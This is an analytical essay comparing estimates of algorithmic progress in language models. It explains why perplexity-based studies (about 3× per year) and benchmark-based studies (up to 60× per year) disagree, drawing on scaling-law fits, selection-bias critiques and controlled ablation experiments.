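# Why loss-based and benchmark-based estimates of algorithmic progress in language models disagree

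## What the competing estimates measure and how far apart they are

Training a language model to predict text takes an enormous amount of computation. The amount needed to reach a given level of quality falls every year because developers find better model designs, training procedures and data. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, even though some of it comes from better data.

Estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues judged quality by how well a model predicts text and found that the computation needed to reach a given quality halved about every eight months, a reduction of nearly 3× per year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used scores on a set of tests instead and estimated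 a reduction of 16× to 60× per year. Because these reductions compound, after two years a model of the same quality needs about an eighth of the original computation on the lower estimate, and between 1/256 and 1/3,600 of it on the higher one.

Forecasters rely heavily on this kind of estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. They did so in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model mainly uses the cost of using AI systems rather than training them, though it also draws on training estimates. Tadepalli finds that published figures for efficiency progress differ by about an order of magnitude, more than for any other input to the model.

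### Compute, loss and scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Researchers usually approximate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this rule to estimate that Meta's Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In post-training, developers tune it on instructions, human feedback and problem solving. Most compute estimates cover only pre-training, largely because developers publish little about post-training.

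Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each actual next token in some held-out text (text kept out of the training data), and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of 7.4, meaning the model is about as unsure of each next token as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely candidates. Lower is better for both. Loss is useful for tracking long trends because it changes smoothly and researchers can run a 2012 model and a 2023 model on the same text. But it leaves out much of what people want from a model. In an account from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where some of the 2024 study's team worked, the team acknowledges that its approach does not measure progress on "downstream tasks like coding and math problems".

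A benchmark score measures how well a finished model answers questions with known answers, usually as the percentage it gets right. MMLU-Pro, for instance, is a difficult multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Unlike the loss of a freshly pre-trained model, a benchmark score also reflects everything developers did after pre-training.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains the efficiency measure with a graph of capability against training compute, with one curve for an old training recipe and another for a new one. The new curve lies further left because the new recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute. The compute-efficiency gain is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given capability divided by the compute the new one needs. If the gain is 3, the new recipe needs a third of the compute. Effective compute is the actual training compute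 multiplied by the gain, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one.

### Turning halving times into yearly rates

Authors report algorithmic progress in different units, such as a halving time or a yearly factor. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every *T* months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) a year, so a halving time of eight months is equivalent to about 2.8× a year and one of two months to 64×. The yearly factor is more sensitive to small differences when halving times are short. It barely changes when the halving time drops from 13 months to 12, but rises from 16× to 64× when the halving time drops from three months to two. The two headline figures in the MIRI study, 16× and 60×, therefore differ by only about one month in halving time.

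Others count orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year is 10^1.76, or about 58×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Economists tend to use log points. In those units, Tadepalli's pooled figure of 0.92 a year is e^0.92, or about 2.5×.

### The estimates side by side

Several other estimates fall between these two and use different measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests into one capability scale, since most single tests saturate within a few years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR called the time horizon. The time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50% success. Mertens and colleagues related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to training compute, release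 period and developer.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides another kind of loss-based figure. Entrants train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026) uses the contest's record history to compare human and AI contributions to a small piece of real research. The starting time was 45 minutes, and *Aster* (2026), a paper about an AI research system, reports a record of 95.2 seconds. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, which summarises METR's analysis, lists 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, with a final time of 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds).

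Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was "maybe ~4x/year", in a passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes.

| Estimate | Period | Yardstick | Stage of training | Method | Central value, per year | Range, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Perplexity on WikiText and Penn Treebank | Pre-training | Scaling law fitted to about 230 models | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
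| MIRI (Scher), 2025 | 2023–2025 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests | Mostly pre-training compute, scores after post-training | Line through the cheapest models to reach each score | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models up to 2025 | Combined capability scale | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model; two alternatives | 6×; alternatives 20× and 10× | 2× to 50×; alternatives 7× to 40× and 2× to 400× |
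| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | Time horizon on software tasks | Mostly pre-training | Statistical model of horizon against compute | About 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | October 2022–March 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Pre-training, plus fine-tuning where known | Regression on 809 models | About 3.5× (7.5× in total) | None per year |
| NanoGPT speedrun | May 2024–March 2026 | Loss of 3.28 on FineWeb | Pre-training of a small model | Fastest run on fixed hardware | About 6.5× (31× in total) | None |
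| Dario Amodei's guess | 2025 | Cost of a given result | Not itemised | Judgement | About 4× | None |

Mertens and colleagues give a total gain, and the yearly rate spreads it evenly over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of their first and last release periods. However, their regression puts the gain at about 7.8× by the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024) and 7.5× by the last, so it looks more like one step than a steady rise. The speedrun measures minutes on fixed chips, so faster code counts as progress even when the number of operations stays the same.

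Amodei's guess is even looser. His examples are in dollars, and he counts more efficient ways of running a model on the hardware as well as changes to the model itself. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this may count some gains twice, because when engineers recover efficiency lost by connecting more chips, outsiders already see the result as growth in compute.

The estimates also have wide ranges. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues first gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, or 1.8× to 6.3× a year. A later version of the paper widened this to about two to 22 months at 90% confidence, which gives the 1.5× to 64× above. Read literally, the best-known loss-based study does not rule out even the 60× figure. The wide interval mostly reflects thin data, and the real disagreement is over the central values. A 2026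 review by Epoch AI, the source of several ranges in the table, gave a best guess of 10× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, counting post-training, and warned against putting much trust in any particular number.

The estimates in the table also don't divide neatly into low loss-based figures and high benchmark-based ones. Whitfill and colleagues and Mertens and colleagues both measured performance on tasks and got close to 3×, while the speedrun, which is purely loss-based, gives twice that. Method is at least part of what the highest figures have in common, since Scher tracked the cheapest model to reach each score rather than the average efficiency of many models. The intervals are wide enough that this pattern could be luck, but the choice between loss and benchmarks is too simple an explanation for the disagreement.

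### Catching up and pushing the frontier

"Progress" can mean two things here. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A government or a small company can use it to estimate when last year's best model will come within its budget. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. It is the quantity that matters for predicting the leading models.

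If every improvement reduced the compute needed at each performance level by the same factor, one number would describe both the savings for a developer catching up and the gains for a developer at the frontier. A factor of 3 would let the first match last year's model with a third of the compute, and would give the second the performance that previously required three times the compute. Distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, affects the two differently. It can copy existing abilities with very little compute but, as Epoch AI points out, does not let a developer surpass the stronger model with the same compute budget. Improvements that save more in larger training runs also affect the two differently.

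Scher explicitly set out to measure catch-up progress. The speedrun also measures it, because its target is the loss of a model the size of GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019. Ho and colleagues in 2024 fitted a single exponential gain to models of all sizes, so their rate has to represent both catch-up and frontier progress, and they used it to estimate how much effective compute had grown at the frontier. Ho and colleagues in 2025 and Whitfill and colleagues also estimated a general multiplier on compute, although the 10× alternative in the 2025 paper comes from observing catch-up directly. Amodei was describing how much more a leading company gets from its training budget, which is closest to frontier progress.

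Mertens and colleagues found that increased training compute accounts for the entire gain in score between the best model of their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of their last, GPT-4.5. That increase was nearly 5,000-fold, based on outside estimates of GPT-4.5's size. They also tracked the smallest model to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, which is a low threshold. Its training compute fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Their data span at most two and a half years, so these are yearly rates of at least 4.8× and 36×. The same dataset therefore supports a yearly rate of roughly 3.5× for the progress that all developers share and 36× or more for the smallest model above a low threshold.

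### Why a steep test score cannot create the gap alone

One possible explanation for the gap is how test scores change with loss. Small models often score near chance, and then scores rise sharply over a narrow range of loss. Steady 3× progress in loss may therefore look like 60× progress on such a test.

Suppose that a model's benchmark score depends only on its loss, through a fixed relationship in which a lower loss always means a higher score. Each score then corresponds to exactly one loss. If a score of 40% corresponds to a loss of 2.0, the models that score at least 40% are the same models that have a loss of 2.0 or lower. In any year, the least compute needed to reach that score is therefore also the least compute needed to reach that loss, so both fall by the same factor over time.

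Suppose last year's recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.0 and 10²⁵ to reach 1.9, and this year's needs a third as much at every loss. Suppose also that test scores rise steeply as loss falls, from 40% at a loss of 2.0 to 70% at 1.9. The compute needed to score 40% then drops from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the compute needed to score 70% drops from 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the saving is 3× at both scores.

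Training with this year's recipe on the full 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss only to about 1.95, and perplexity from 7.4 to 7.0, but it raises the score from 40% to about 55%. Last year's recipe would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same score, so the gain is still 3×. The steepness of the score curve affects how many points a given saving in compute adds, but not the size of the saving.

Whitfill and colleagues build the same idea into their theory. They write the time horizon as *F*(*AC*), where *C* is training compute, *A* is the algorithmic multiplier and *F* can be any differentiable function. Doubling *A* therefore has the same effect as doubling *C*, whatever the shape of *F*.

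The argument applies only to a score and its matching loss. If savings differ between small and large training runs, a 3× saving at a loss of 2.0 may not hold at 1.9. The argument also fails near chance or near 100%, where the score barely changes with loss and so no longer corresponds to a single loss.

### What could create it

Steepness does not explain the gap, so something else must account for the factor of about 5 between 3× and 16×, or of 20 between 3× and 60×.

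The relationship between loss and benchmark score may itself change. Post-training, training data chosen with particular tasks in mind, and test questions that leak into the training data can all raise a score without changing the loss. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that data probably improves benchmarks and applications more than perplexity. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of an MMLU-Pro score (the logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%). By a rough calculation at that rate, going from 3× to 16× a year would take an extra 0.57 in log-odds each year, enough to lift a score of 50% to 64% with no change in loss. For 60×, the score would have to rise from 50% to 74%. One good round of post-training might produce that gain, but repeating it every year is harder to believe.

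There is some evidence that the link between loss and test scores changes over time. If each test's link were fixed, every test would show the same saving in compute, whatever the link's shape. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was worth 7.5× on MMLU-Pro but 11× on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and they suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the high end of the scores that models reach on six tests at each level of pre-training compute. Curves fitted to earlier models held up well for later ones on four of the six tests, while the curve for mathematical reasoning kept advancing. If later models had only needed less compute to reach a given loss, all six curves should have shifted, although a modest shift is hard to see where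 a curve is nearly flat.

Uncounted compute would have a similar effect. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, researchers typically count only the small model's training run, and Epoch AI notes that the missing compute then shows up as an efficiency gain. Researchers also mostly leave out post-training runs and the extra compute that reasoning models use to write out long intermediate steps before each answer.

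The fixed-link argument applies only when researchers choose models by the same rule for both kinds of estimate, and they do not. In 2024, Ho and colleagues fitted a trend through many models, good and bad, while Scher kept only the record holders. That choice can matter a great deal, because Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, even among models from the same developer.

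The studies also cover different years. The 2024 study's data stop in 2023, about where Scher's begin, so if progress sped up between the two periods, each could be right about its own. Amodei thinks progress has sped up significantly since 2020, when his team published a paper with a figure of about 1.68× a year.

Finally, the training runs differ in size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that all the innovations tested, combined, saved about 7.9× in compute over an older type of network at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, and that the savings depend strongly on scale. Epoch AI extrapolates the same experiments to 10²³ FLOP and gets more than 20,000×. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* identifies scale as a limitation of the speedrun, because entrants all train one small model and their results cannot show what the improvements would save in a large one.

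## Estimates from perplexity across published models

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress was nearly 3× a year, using a statistical method that researchers first applied to image recognition. The work on images also showed that the measured rate of progress depends on the performance level chosen for the measurement.

### Forerunners in image recognition

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured the fall in compute needed to match AlexNet, the neural network that set the ImageNet image-classification record in 2012. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found a 44-fold reduction, which is a halving every 16 months, or about 1.68× a year. This is the 2020 figure Amodei referred to.

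Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed in 2022 that this kind of estimate can vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy threshold. Epoch AI explains in its summary of their work that early models need only a little extra compute to reach an easy threshold, so better algorithms seem to matter little. At a hard threshold, early models might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute, so almost all of the gain seems to come from better algorithms.

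A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose an old method has an error rate of 20% plus 80%/*C*^(1/3), where *C* is compute in arbitrary units, and a new method has an error rate of 10% plus the same term. To reach 40% error, the old method needs 64 units and the new one 19, a 3.4× reduction. To reach 25%, they need 4,096 and 152, a 27× reduction. The old method cannot reach 20% error with any finite amount of compute.

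*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), a blog post by Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, describes a second ambiguity in the same numbers. The new method reaches 30% error with 64 units of compute, and the old one would need 512 units to match that. The new method therefore needs 3.4× less compute to equal the old one's result (catch-up progress), while the old method needs 8× more to equal the new one's (frontier progress).

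To avoid choosing a threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to about a hundred image models and estimated the rate of progress from its coefficients, which in effect averages over thresholds. They got a halving time of nine months, or about 2.5× a year, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. Ho notes in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the method needs a lot of data and assumes a form of equation that is unlikely to be exactly right.

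### From image models to language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to text. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and ran 25 evaluations themselves. The test texts were two sets of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, and the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. About 230 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the required perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training data size. The main fit used at most three models per paper, since models from one paper tend to resemble each other. It also left out distilled and compressed models, and models that look up text in an external store, because the team expected these to scale differently.

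The starting point was a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's loss to its size and its training data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and dataset are, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

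To represent progress, Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the publication date *Y*:

*N*_eff = *N* · e^(α′(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* · e^(β′(*Y* − *Y*₀))

A later model behaves like an earlier model with more parameters or more data. Substituting effective parameters and effective data into the scaling law gives each term a coefficient for scale (α or β) and one for time (α_year or β_year). Each year, effective data grows by a factor of e^(β_year/β) and effective parameters by a factor of e^(α_year/α). Because training compute is roughly 6*ND*, the yearly gain in compute efficiency is the product of these two factors.

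The fitted coefficients were about 0.030 for β and 0.038 for β_year, so effective data grew by a factor of e^1.27, or about 3.5×, a year. A 2023 model trained on a billion tokens therefore does as well on the data term as a 2020 model trained on 45 billion. The yearly coefficient for effective model size was almost zero, but the fit does not reliably separate gains in effective model size from gains in effective data. When the team refitted the equation to resampled data, one yearly coefficient rose as the other fell, and only their combined effect was stable. Epoch AI adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to effective model size instead.

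The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by fitting each to all the models except one, predicting the missing model's loss, and repeating this for every model. Their preferred version omits irreducible loss, because their data could not determine it, and uses one rate of progress for all three test texts. It accounted for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Versions in which the exponents changed over time, so that progress saved more compute in larger runs, predicted almost as well. The data therefore can't show whether a year of progress reduces compute by the same factor at every scale, so the single yearly rate is partly an assumption.

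The preferred equation gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling the different forms of the equation gave 7.5 months, close to the "roughly eight months" in the abstract. The pooled figure, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, against a roughly million-fold increase in actual compute. Ho and colleagues caution that they saw no gain that large in their data. They also estimated that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, was equivalent to a 9.6-fold increase in compute, or nearly two years of progress.

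### How firm the eight months are

The interval was 5 to 14 months in the March 2024 preprint and 2 to 22 months in the NeurIPS conference version, but much of the widening arises because the two versions report different kinds of interval. The preprint's covers only the preferred equation, while the conference paper's covers the pooled results, which also reflect uncertainty about which equation is right. Between the two versions, the 95% interval for the preferred equation went from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8, and the pooled one from 1.5–17.6 to 0.9–24.6. Ho and colleagues attribute these changes to corrected data errors and a new pooling method that gives more weight to differences between equations.

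Parker Whitfill, who led the time-horizon study, found a bug in the code. Epoch AI reports that the bug did not change the numbers much.

Other choices made more difference. The table collects the variants that Ho and colleagues tried, with the halving times converted to yearly factors.

| Variant | Halving time, months | Interval, months | Central rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9× |
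| Different forms of the equation, pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 3.0× |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 (90%) | 4.3× |
| Adding an effect of vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) | 4.5× |
| Adding irreducible loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) | 4.7× |
| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) | 6.3× |
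| Counting repeated passes over the data in full | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) | 16× |
| Counting repeated passes with diminishing returns | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) | 12× |
| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 (95%) | 4.2× |
| Direct comparison of models near Megatron-LM's perplexity | 11.7 | None | 2.0× |
| Direct comparison of models near ALiBi's perplexity | 16.6 | None | 1.7× |

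Most of the variants give faster progress than the headline estimate, and those that count repeated passes over the data give much faster progress. The main analysis defines *D* as the size of the dataset, however many times the model goes through it. Training compute depends on all tokens processed, including repeats, so the headline estimate strictly measures a reduction in parameters times distinct data. Some of the papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over their data. If those are mostly early papers with small datasets, counting the passes raises the compute estimates for early models and therefore the estimated rate of later progress.

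One version of the best-known loss-based study gives 16× a year, the same as Scher's median from benchmarks. I would not give it much weight, though, because it drops about 100 models for which the number of passes over the training data is unknown. If the team instead assumes one pass for those models, there is no statistically significant progress. Ho and colleagues also doubt that repeated passes should be counted in full, since a tenth pass over the same text teaches a model much less than new text would.

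The direct comparisons suggest the opposite. The team looked for later models with about the same perplexity as two reference models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, and fitted a line through their training compute. Scher used a similar method on benchmark scores, but on perplexity it gives only 1.7× to 2× a year. Tracking compute at a fixed level of performance therefore can't by itself explain the high benchmark figures. But the team prefers its equation to these comparisons because there were few models to compare.

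Small differences in how researchers measure perplexity also matter, because loss falls so slowly with compute. In the fitted equation, loss falls roughly as *C*^(−1/20), so tripling the compute lowers loss by about 5% and perplexity by about 10%, the same as one year of algorithmic progress. Undoing some quirks in how WikiText-103 splits up words improved perplexity by the same 10% in one case, and switching from whole words to word fragments cut it by 30% in another. Ho and colleagues reply that a one-off change of this kind adds noise, and that evaluation practice would have to become more lenient year after year to produce the whole trend.

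Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress sped up, since a speed-up could explain why studies of later years find higher rates. They let the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The rate was higher after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017. They see no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though they note that their data could easily miss a smaller one.

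### Whitfill's objection

Model builders increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. If every model in a given year had used the same compute, separating them would be impossible, so the method depends on models that were unusually large or small for their year. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a post about the work on image models, one of the researchers says that more of these unusual models would help substantially. But techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, so training small modern models would skew the estimates.

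Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, asks why some models were unusually large in the first place. Ho and colleagues' equation implies that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. In reality some are ahead, and developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill adds a term ε for how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for the year. Leaving aside model size and irreducible loss, the equation becomes

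ln *L* = ln *B* − β ln *D* − β_year(*Y* − *Y*₀) − βε

and the rate of progress is β_year/β. Since nobody observes ε, the regression leaves it out, and if ε is correlated with *D*, the estimates of both coefficients are wrong.

If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, their low loss looks like the effect of data alone, so β is too high. Dataset growth then seems to explain more of the improvement over the years than it does, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The bias reverses if a developer with better methods can release the leading model without scaling up, while its weaker competitors compensate with more data. Data then looks less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

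Whitfill simulated both cases using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set the true rate at 45% a year, measured as an exponent (a factor of e^0.45, or about 1.6×). The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the sizes of these errors seriously, since they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ. If I apply his formula for the bias to a measured 3× a year and keep his other assumptions, I get a true rate of about 5× with the positive correlation and 1.8× with the negative one. Neither is close to 16×, although larger differences between developers would produce a larger bias.

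Whitfill's only evidence on the direction of the bias comes from controlled experiments, which hold algorithms fixed. They put β at around 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. As a first pass, he concludes that the study may overstate progress by a factor of about nine. The factor applies to the exponent, so 3× a year would become about 1.13× a year.

I think this overstates the problem. Whitfill says that the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that it comes from the range of model sizes in their data, where equations with quite different exponents have similar slopes. They also point out that a 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.048, almost the same as theirs.

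The two values of β also describe different quantities. The controlled experiments behind the 0.37 measure how fast the loss above the irreducible floor shrinks, while the preferred equation has no floor and describes the whole loss. If nine-tenths of a model's loss were irreducible, an exponent of 0.37 on the remainder would look like 0.037 on the total. The yearly coefficient would shrink in the same proportion, so their ratio, the rate of progress, would stay about the same. Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing floor explains the gap, because adding one barely changed their exponents. But this is a weak test, because their fit put the floor for WikiText-103 at about zero, which can't be right for real text.

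In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks several-fold progress per year is likely, partly because different methods give similar estimates. This similarity only partly answers the objection, because Whitfill's argument applies to nearly any estimate from models that developers chose to build, including those based on benchmarks. Whitfill's preferred remedy is controlled training runs, in which the researcher sets the compute.

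### What perplexity on fixed text leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of how much the compute needed to reach a given perplexity has fallen would miss some of what has made models more useful. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a reasoning problem, and a new model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% where the old model gave it 1%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045, about 4% of a typical year's progress. On a test made up of such problems, the score would rise from about 1% to about 90%.

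Post-training makes the difference larger because it doesn't train a model to predict the next word of a Wikipedia article. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that are correct, can both raise perplexity on ordinary text because the tuned model assigns more probability to text that looks like an assistant's reply. Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training and did not measure this effect, so its size is an open question here. Epoch AI lists individual post-training techniques that are usually worth 5× to 30× in compute, and loss-based estimates leave out these gains.

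Changes in training data can raise or lower perplexity. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, while keeping the total amount of data fixed, cut its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. At 10% a year, that is nearly four years of progress, much of it presumably because the training data became more similar to the test. Replacing some of the prose with computer code or worked mathematics would make the model better at programming or mathematics, but might make it slightly worse at predicting encyclopedia articles. As developers have moved towards training on more code and mathematics, WikiText perplexity has probably become a worse measure of their progress.

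Average loss also reflects little of the value of increasing a model's context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. But a model that can read a whole book can do things that a model limited to a few pages can't, even though this ability doesn't lower its perplexity on short passages. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that context lengths grew slowly until about 2022 and then very quickly, while perplexity kept falling at a fairly steady rate.

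## Controlled training runs that hold loss or model size fixed

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech did the kind of controlled training runs that Whitfill recommends. They wanted to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published results.

### Replacing one component at a time

The team trained a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text. In each ablation experiment, they replaced one modern component with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on held-out text. They chose 5.3, an easy target equivalent to a perplexity of about 200, because every altered version could reach it.

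| Modern component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating vectors | Adding sine and cosine waves to the input | 1.44× |
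| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

The savings from individual changes overlap, so multiplying them overstates the combined gain. The team built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, rescaling, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that the modern version should need 3.55× less compute, but it needed only 1.33× less. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Here the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so the overlap seems to lie almost entirely among the later refinements to the Transformer.

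The team attributes this to modern components working well together. Swapping single parts therefore exaggerates how much each one contributed, much as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. The 1.33× estimate is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7× for the retro Transformer and 5.9× for the LSTM.

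Some inventions are hard to test in small models, so the team took estimates for them from other papers. They allowed 2× for mixture of experts (a design in which only a few of many sub-networks process each token), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these come to about 76×, roughly 1/290 of 22,000×.

### Savings that grow with the training run

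To look for the missing gains, the team trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. For each kind of network they fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each level of compute:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α)

*C* is training compute, and 1.9 is the team's estimate of the irreducible loss for this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

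At a loss of 5.3 the Transformer needed 7.9× less compute than the LSTM. At a harder threshold, which the fitted curves place at a loss of about 4.4, it needed 29× less. If the Transformer saved the same factor at every scale, the two numbers would be equal. Solving the equation for *C* shows why they differ:

*C* = (*A* / (*L* − 1.9))^(1/α)

The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as (*L* − 1.9)^(−4.2). Lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 shrinks the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5, which multiplies the ratio by about 3.6, from 7.9× to roughly 29×. The saving is therefore scale-dependent, as it was for the image classifiers. Their saving grew because the old method had a higher error floor, whereas here both networks have the same floor and the LSTM approaches it more slowly.

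Scale dependence also makes the compute savings larger at the frontier than when matching an older model. According to the fitted curves, a modern Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using about 1/370 of the compute. An LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with that same amount. Both figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

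Most other changes barely affected the exponent. The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, and a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent improved with scale at nearly the same rate as one trained with AdamW.

The second large scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and training data at similar rates. Gundlach's team calculated this gain without testing it experimentally. They assumed Chinchilla's formula for loss was correct and worked out how much extra compute Kaplan's advice would have required.

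With 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's rule can match the Kaplan model's loss with about a seventh of the compute. The reduction is only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²², so following Kaplan's rule wasted little compute until training runs became very large. Developers may not have followed Kaplan's rule closely, in which case the real reduction could be larger or smaller.

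Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for the same effect in somewhat larger models. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, then counted the steps each variant needed to match an unmodified baseline's loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change to the baseline | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
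|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run the same calculation | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
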